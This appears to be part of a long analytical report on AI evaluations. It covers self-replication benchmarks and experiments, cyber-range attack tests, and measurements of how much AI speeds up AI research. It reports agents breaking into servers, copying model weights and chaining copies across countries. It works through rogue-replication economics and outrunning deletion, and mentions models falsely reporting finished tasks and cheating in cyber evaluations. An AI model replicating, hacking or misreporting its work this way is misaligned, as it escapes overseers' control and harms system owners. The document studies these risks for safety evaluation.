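The institute ran seven models on RepliBench's 20 families of tasks. The best model scored above 50% on 15 families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted. The institute's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

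This result is measured as pass@10, which normally means the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so it does not show that more than half of all attempts succeeded. An agent that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts at a task has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

Allowing ten attempts at each part greatly raises an agent's chance of success when it must complete several parts. Suppose replication needs four parts in a row and an agent has a 6.7% chance per attempt at each. Its chance of completing all four is about 1 in 50,000 with one attempt at each part, and about 1 in 16 with ten.

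The models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface, such as choosing and renting a server or sending a cryptocurrency payment. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They never passed the identity checks that banks use, though the institute expected newer image generators to change that soon. They also struggled to set up lasting deployments from scratch and to get weights past realistic defences.

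Some scores may be too low for reasons unrelated to ability. Models sometimes reported finishing a task without having done anything, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

On 11 of the benchmark's 20 families, the UK AI Security Institute found a success rate below 5% for the best model of early 2023 and above 60% for two models by summer 2025. These rates are averages over 11 different evaluations, so they could hide a sharp threshold in any of them. The leading models were still best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at copying themselves onto machines and staying there. The institute considered success in real conditions unlikely, because an agent would have to complete several such stages in sequence without anyone noticing.

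### Copying on a machine that permits it

By then, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had announced that AI could replicate itself. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told agents to start a copy of themselves "on the local device" and let them work without help. An agent based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and one based on Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five. OpenAI and Google had recently reported that their own, stronger models posed little risk of self-replication.

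The results conflict less than they appear to. The Fudan agents had to identify their own components, start a second copy of the model and its scaffold, and check that the copy responded. This took competence, and some trials failed. In one, the agent killed the process running its own model, apparently to resolve a suspected conflict between programs. But the machine belonged to people who wanted the experiment to work, and the agents did not have to earn money, get past an owner who objected or keep the copy running afterwards. Copying files is a necessary step towards operating independently, and probably one of the easier ones when the machine's owner allows it.

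A later, larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems ten times each, and 11 of them made at least one working copy. The study's definition of self-replication still refers to a device that the system "has access to". In one comparison, the success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

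Pan and his co-authors also describe a threshold, having observed replication only in models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability. This is weaker evidence of a sharp boundary than it sounds, because a model that succeeds in 5% of trials has about a 60% chance of failing all ten. The smallest and largest models compared also came from different families, so they differed in more than size. The data fit an ability that rises gradually and becomes visible at a score of about 39 just as well as they fit one that begins there.

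### From 6% to 81%

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested agents on the whole replication task instead of its separate parts. An agent had to break into a deliberately weak server and start a copy of a language model on it. The run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests.

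Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, or 6%. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36, or 81%. Both figures exclude runs in which the model refused to take part; counting refusals as failures lowers the second to 72%. Air and colleagues also recorded how far each run got through eight milestones, which shows where the models failed.

| Model | Released | Broke in | Weights on the target | Copy started | Copy worked | Average share of milestones reached |
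|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% | 79% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's counts and does not appear in the paper itself. For the Claude models, this partial score rises by 17 points and then by 11, while success on the whole task rises by 10 points and then by 65. This is a threshold in task success with no visible jump in the partial score. Most of the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 came at the final step, where the share of runs that got a copy working after starting one rose from 23% to 85%.

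METR's repeated runs had suggested that models could go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at a particular task within a release or two. Here the change took one release and about three months. Opus 4.5's milestone results gave some warning, since it usually got the copy started. The GPT models' results gave less. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1 ever produced a working copy, and GPT-5.1 reached a slightly smaller share of the milestones than GPT-5, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of its runs.

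The two headline numbers measure success at a narrower task than "self-replication" suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of these models on their own servers, so the agents installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, instead of themselves. In every run in the comparison, the agents attacked the same server, which had one simple weakness and no further defences. They did not have to find the server themselves. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts worried less about AI getting out of control by itself than about criminals using agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking.

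Some open models copied themselves. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of the runs it did not refuse, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, and the copies continued the chain to Finland and India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes and needed no human help after the first instruction.

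One chain succeeded, but each step usually failed in the repeated trials. Qwen3.5-122B made the first copy 19% of the time. The researchers then restored copies from successful runs, and these made the second and third copies 9% and 6% of the time, on different targets. If every copy had only one attempt, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

### Paying for itself and staying ahead

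None of these agents had to pay for anything. Air and colleagues credit METR with introducing the rogue-replication threat model in 2024, which treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions such agents would have to meet. Their expected income must at least cover the cost of running the model, using tools and services, renting machines, making payments and recovering from failures. New copies must also start faster than defenders take old ones down.

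A population of copies can shrink even if each copy earns more than it costs to run. Suppose, as an invented example, that copies pool their money, and each earns $60 a day, costs $40 a day to run and survives for 15 days. Each then contributes $300 over its lifetime. If setting up a new copy costs $200, that pays for one and a half successors, so the population grows. If earnings fall by one sixth, to $50 a day, each copy still makes a profit, but the margin is so thin that its contribution halves to $150. That pays for only three quarters of a successor, so the population shrinks.

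Real figures suggest that margins would be thin, at least for weaker models. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That would barely cover the cheapest rent, and the income would probably fall once other agents did the same.

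Qu and colleagues treat a 2025 success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, as evidence that agents cannot yet earn a steady living. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3% on the same test. To make a profit, an agent would still have to find clients, get paid and cover its costs, but lack of saleable skill is a far smaller obstacle than it was.

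The agents that earn the most face another obstacle because they depend on a developer's service. An agent that uses Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's service stops working if Anthropic closes its account, however much money it has. An agent that runs an open model on its own machine avoids this dependence but earns less. This tradeoff may not last long, since the UK institute's report put open models four to eight months behind closed ones.

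Agents that steal computing power don't need an income, so their growth depends on replicating faster than they are deleted. In Palisade's tests each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. On those figures a copy would have time for more than 200 attempts. At the 33% success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, slightly more than three attempts would push the growth factor above one. An intruder that occupies an expensive processor around the clock might be noticed much sooner than a typical one, but even one day would allow at least 24 attempts.

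These calculations assume an unlimited supply of machines as vulnerable as Palisade's. Each target must be reachable, be poorly defended and have suitable processors, and few machines on the internet meet all three conditions. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck to replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

### Which part holds the others back

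The main obstacles to autonomous replication have changed as models have improved. In 2023, agents failed at nearly everything beyond simple tasks. In 2025, the main obstacles were passing identity checks, getting past realistic security around weights, and setting up deployments that last. By early 2026, the best model could usually install a working copy on a poorly defended server. The remaining difficulties are finding machines, paying for them or breaking into better-defended ones, and keeping access to them. A model whose weights a company guards must also obtain those weights, a problem the Palisade experiment avoided by supplying a substitute.

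If every part of replication is necessary, an agent cannot replicate more often than it succeeds at its worst part, so scores on separate parts give only an upper limit on its success at the whole task. The average score is much less useful. GPT-5 reached 65% of Palisade's milestones on average but never produced a working copy, because it always failed to start one. To judge how close a model is to replicating, evaluators should look first at its lowest score on any part.

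An agent's lowest score on any part of replication limits its overall ability to replicate only if it cannot bypass that part. A human accomplice can pass an identity check for it, and a model whose weights are already public does not have to steal them. The models' complete failure on RepliBench's identity checks was therefore reassuring about agents that act alone and need to use a bank, but less so about others.

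Testing each step separately can also make replication look easier than it is, because it leaves out the transitions between steps. In the runs with Qwen3.5-122B, one agent broke into the server and was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying. Of the 30 runs in which the first agent gained full control of the server, only 15 started the second agent. Separate tests of breaking in and copying, each with a clean start, would have missed the 15 failures. The AI Security Institute similarly acknowledges that RepliBench can support a claim that a model is unable to replicate but cannot establish that it is able to.

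Persistence has the least evidence behind it. The Fudan and Palisade trials counted a copy as a success once it was running and responding, and Palisade's researchers stopped their chain after the third copy. No defender was looking for any of these copies. The AI Security Institute named whole-job tests in realistic security environments as a priority in 2025, but warned that the complexity of real systems makes them very hard to build. A useful test would have defenders try to find and delete the copies, and would measure how many successors each copy made before it was deleted.

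## Multi-step cyberattack simulations

Evaluators already have tests of the whole job in computer security, but not in replication. The UK's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets agents try to take them over from start to finish. In its first ranges, the institute recorded both how many steps an agent completed and whether the agent finished the attack. Those ranges are therefore probably the clearest test of whether steadily improving skill can lead to sudden success.

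### How the ranges work

The first study, summarised in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems*, tested seven language models on two purpose-built cyber ranges. The larger range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps in a fixed order, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The smaller range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both, the agent starts with access to the network.

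The institute also has a collection of "narrow" tasks, each testing a particular security skill in a self-contained setting. A model that scores well on these tasks may still fail at a whole attack. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or fix their own errors.

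In the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but fell behind on The Last Ones. It kept pace for 11 steps and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16. The institute cautions that step counts alone are not enough to tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a security skill or because it cannot sustain a long operation.

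### More computing, more steps

The institute limits how many tokens a model may process in each run. On The Last Ones, the limit was 100 million for most models but 10 million for two older ones, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing their final step counts with those of newer models would therefore exaggerate progress.

Average step counts kept rising with the token budget. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute expected further gains beyond 100 million tokens. Newer models also benefit more from a bigger budget. A post listed in the institute's *Updates on AISI's work* concludes that raising the token limit changes how fast the leading models appear to improve.

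A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. A model that fails at the institute's limit might succeed with ten times the budget, so the date of a first completion depends partly on spending.

### From 16 steps to all 32

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete a range from start to finish. It finished the range The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

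A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer saved version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten.

| Model | Released | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions | Completion rate expected if all steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | none | 8% |
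| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Tested by May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 | – |

The figure for Opus 4.5 is inferred from the later finding that GLM-5.2 got about as far. The last column is a calculation, not a result from the institute. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of completing every step and that a run ends at the first failure. An average of 16 steps then implies a 95.3% chance of completing each step, and an average of 22 implies 97.6%.

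### Was the first completion predictable?

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 never completed the full simulation, while Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. This improvement was much easier to anticipate from the average number of steps completed, which rose by about five in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. At that rate, the average would have reached about 20 two months later, in early April, close to the 22 that Mythos Preview achieved.

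If anything, a warning based on the equal-steps calculation would have come too early, since the calculation implies that Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of its ten runs, and it finished none. This isn't a serious failure with so few runs, because a model with a 22% chance of finishing would still fail all ten about 9% of the time.

But the steps were probably not equally hard. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in its ten attempts, 96 of them in the three successful runs. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of the six-step rise in the average came from the successful runs. Under the equal-steps calculation, the failed runs would have averaged about 13 or 14 steps. The higher actual figure suggests that the early steps were easier than the later ones, where the agents tended to get stuck.

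This pattern suggests a difficult stretch past the middle, with easier steps after it. If so, success depends more on getting past a few obstacles than on improving slightly at all 32 steps. The average step count would then help show when a model is nearing the difficult stretch, but it would be a poor guide to when the model will get through. Reporting the success rate at each step among the runs that reached it would be more useful, as Palisade's milestone counts did for replication.

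Cooling Tower illustrates the same problem. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so its failure to complete the range is weak evidence about how well it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

Luck also affects samples this small. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of finishing The Last Ones, results at least as far apart as three and six out of ten would occur about a quarter of the time, so the doubling of completions is weak evidence by itself. The institute is right that a later version of the same model can be notably more capable, and the Cooling Tower results are some evidence that this one is.

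### Did these models break the trend?

The step counts show no clear break. Averages of about 11, 16 and 22, at intervals of roughly two months, look like steady, fast progress that reached the end of the chain. But three averages could hide a lot of variation, and the count is capped at 32, so it becomes less informative once models start finishing the chain.

On narrow tasks, by contrast, progress was rapid but fairly gradual up to late 2025. The UK AI Security Institute found that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of security tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, measured at an 80% success rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and the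 institute could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

The size of the break is very uncertain because few of the tasks were still hard enough to test the models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the data don't show how long a task would have to be before it began to fail. The break is much smaller on METR's software tasks. The institute calculated that adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortens the doubling time since late 2024 only from 4.2 months to 4.0.

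The narrow skills may also have jumped in spring 2026, so the evidence does not fit the simplest version of the threshold claim, in which every component skill improves on trend and only whole-task success changes abruptly.

Two rival developers reached this level in the same month, so a secret technique at one company is an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics of Anthropic's claims had pointed to GPT-5.5's similar results on a range of security benchmarks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute increasingly sees skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Shah's argument about steady selection is weakest for abilities like this, which developers may advance without aiming to.

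### A harder range falls at once

After April the institute built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

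The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

This change is sharper than the one on The Last Ones, where the first models to succeed still failed most of the time. Zero Energy has no planted chain of steps on which to compare the two models, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a graded comparison on other security challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category.

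The improvement from 15% to 38% is large, but much smaller than a jump from none to all. It is the same change in odds as going from 35% to 65% on a single task. The two results are compatible if Zero Energy's difficulty happened to fall between the two models' abilities.

The completion rate also doesn't measure progress beyond the threshold. Both Astra models completed every run, but Constantin reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per successful run for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. For an attacker with many targets, these savings in time and money could matter as much as a model's first successful run.

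Some other developers' models had not reached the same point. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November. They performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones, but neither completed the institute's hardest range. Because published weights can't be withdrawn, Kimi K3.1 Pro's later release may matter more for real attacks than the date of the first success.

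### What the simulations leave out

The early ranges have no defenders watching the network, lack much of the usual defensive software, and do not penalize an agent for setting off an alert. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access.

Zero Energy removes only some of these limitations. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching there either, and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public version will do, which is reasonable for measuring ability but makes the result a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could achieve.

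Cheating is another possible problem. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding it in all of its cyber evaluations. Completing a full simulation is therefore good evidence of skill only if someone has checked how the agent did it.

Defenders could greatly reduce the completion rate. Suppose an agent finishes a 32-step attack 60% of the time when nobody is watching, and a defender has a 1% chance of catching it at each step. It would finish undetected about 43% of the time. With a 5% chance per step, that falls to about 12%. A failed attempt can also make later ones harder, because a company that notices it may close the security gap before the next.

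However, the all-or-nothing score can understate the danger of an unfinished attack, because an intruder might steal something valuable long before controlling the whole network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model building on another model's progress, which saved time and money. If agents can continue each other's work, no single agent has to complete the whole chain.

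RAND also calls for tests with active defenders. The AI Security Institute said in May that it was adding active defences to its evaluations. Recording how many steps an agent completes in those tests, as well as whether it finishes the attack, would show whether better agents are caught later or are no longer caught.

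## Trials and records of AI's contribution to AI research

Cyber ranges test what an agent can do alone. In AI research, people and agents still work together, so any feedback loop depends on uplift, meaning how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. Some researchers measure uplift in trials that allow AI for some work and forbid it for the rest. AI companies also keep records of the code, experiments and tasks their agents handle. Trials isolate the effect of AI better, but the records cover the work that produces the next model.

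### A trial in which AI slowed people down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial that METR researchers ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real jobs their project needed done, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random whether AI was allowed for each job. The 246 jobs took two hours on average. When programmers could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

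Tasks took programmers 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

The design fixes a weakness in earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or contributions and found gains of 14% to 51%. Programmers who use AI may write longer code for the same job, or split one job into several contributions. In this study, programmers had to define each job before they knew whether they could use AI for it.

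The trial's conditions were hard for an AI tool, though. The programmers knew their projects very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. The trial is good evidence that early-2025 tools slowed these programmers down, but fairly weak evidence about the tools' effect on people writing a program from scratch.

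### Why the trial was hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the original programmers, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new programmers the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models speed programmers up materially, which is a stronger claim than the raw results support, because both intervals include no effect.

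METR believes in a larger speed-up mainly because some work never entered the trial. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to 1.8 hours and the other four to 24 minutes, which saves 38% of the total time. If the programmer leaves the four jobs that AI shortens most out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 10%.

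METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Timing became unreliable too, because programmers running several agents at once worked on something else while they waited.

The refusals are some evidence that AI had become very useful, but they don't prove it, because the programmers in the first trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

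### Comparing one model with another

METR's November 2026 pilot avoided refusals by letting every participant use AI. Participants all tried to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning means giving a trained model further training). METR randomly assigned each of them to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human work. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

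This figure compares two models, so it does not measure how much either one helps relative to no AI. If METR repeated the trial with each new model, it could multiply the ratios to show whether uplift was growing steadily or accelerating.

Reaching the same result sooner is also worth less when returns are diminishing. If a participant with the better model halves the script's running time in 4.4 hours but cuts only another 2% by the end of the day, they finish only slightly ahead. The pilot used a single optimisation task, which is the kind of work that suits agents best.

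### Felt speed and measured speed

Surveys are far cheaper than trials. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. Their median estimates were that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

AI can speed up tasks by more than it increases the value of the work, partly because it changes which tasks people do. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI the researcher would never have built it, and the project may hardly need it. Value is therefore a better measure than speed for a feedback loop.

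People in the first trial thought AI cut the time their tasks took by 20%, when it actually increased it by 19%, so they overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. The same correction would reduce the survey's threefold speed-up to twofold, though nobody knows whether it applies to newer tools and more practised users. METR's own staff, who know about this overestimate, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

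METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for basic details such as the wording of the question and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) had already concluded that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report was too small, too coarse and too poorly framed to provide much evidence about risk. The summary of that survey had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

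### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

As Anthropic argues, public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so evidence has to come from inside the companies. OpenAI has published the most. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Until June, their agents' combined running time was less than the time people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices.

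Running time measures how much agents are used and includes time when they make no progress, so success on delegated tasks is more informative. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to review its researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. The company excludes sessions with uncertain outcomes.

The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents have a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

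A doubling in about half a year is fast, but both the agents and the tasks changed. OpenAI's researchers delegate more ambitious work as agents improve. If this month's three-hour tasks are harder than last spring's, the success rate understates the improvement. The rate could also overstate the improvement, because researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and stop delegating the others.

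The unassisted rate leaves out much of what agents contribute. In the six months before September, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who spends five minutes correcting an agent and gets a day's work in return still gains a great deal.

OpenAI's other records are harder to interpret. In August, researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. Questions in an internal technical-support channel fell, apparently because people now ask agents, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what agents wrote, so people were still deciding what to research.

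### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work Claude led.

A model that rates Claude's contribution may be too generous or too harsh, and outsiders cannot check its ratings. "Led" is also an all-or-nothing label, like exact-match scoring of arithmetic. If AI's part in every project rose from 40% to 60%, the share of projects that AI led could go from 0% to 100%.

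Even if Claude did its 26% share instantly, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Any larger speed-up has to come from Claude's help with the other 74%.

Anthropic's records show that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) assumes that people used to spend half their time coding, and that a researcher's output is the square root of code times the square root of all other work. If code rises eightfold and AI doesn't help with the other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

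The answer may depend heavily on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If it can't, and every unit of research needs fixed amounts of both, then even infinitely fast coding would only free the half of a researcher's time spent coding. That would double the other work, and so the useful code could only double too. An eightfold rise in useful code would be impossible, so either code can partly substitute for other work or much of the new code is not useful.

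The second possibility matters because programmers in METR's first trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a job when they could use AI. Dividing by that figure reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold, which lowers the uplift to around two. Researchers may also write code mainly because it has become easy or fun. After allowing for such factors, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree.

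### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in pace?

These records describe activity inside a company, and none directly measures how fast the models improve. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to find that out, and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

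The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raised a similar doubt about a jump in the index, because Anthropic had been behind on it and may only have caught up.

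METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. The public can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the material because publishing it could speed up other developers.

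That is a plausible reason, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe in general terms what they covered. But METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about which interpretation is right, as well as its account of the facts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

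Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic described the speed-up in its public August report as "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling.

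Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of that acceleration is due to AI. Testing ideas takes computing power as well as labour, so a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which is separate from computing power for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that counting the growth in computing power for experiments brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

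A simple version of the calculation uses weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research computing. If both grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The right share depends on what "due to AI" means, since the company might not have bought the extra computing power if AI had not made it useful. The distinction between labour and computing power matters for forecasts because AI labour can multiply as fast as software improves, but computing power depends on chips, electricity and money.

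METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. In a separate evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR concluded that the model it tested was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. So if the pace did double, people were still doing the most important work at the time.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

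If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate the speedup for researchers.

Cotra separates the contribution of training compute to a model's capability from that of better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of compute. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration has to come from algorithms. If compute accounted for half of past progress, then for the rate of progress to double from 1 to 2, with compute still contributing 0.5, the contribution from algorithms has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5, a threefold increase. If compute accounted for a third, the increase is 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

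Algorithmic progress requires both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so the pace is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power for experiments stays on its previous trend, doubling the pace requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much.

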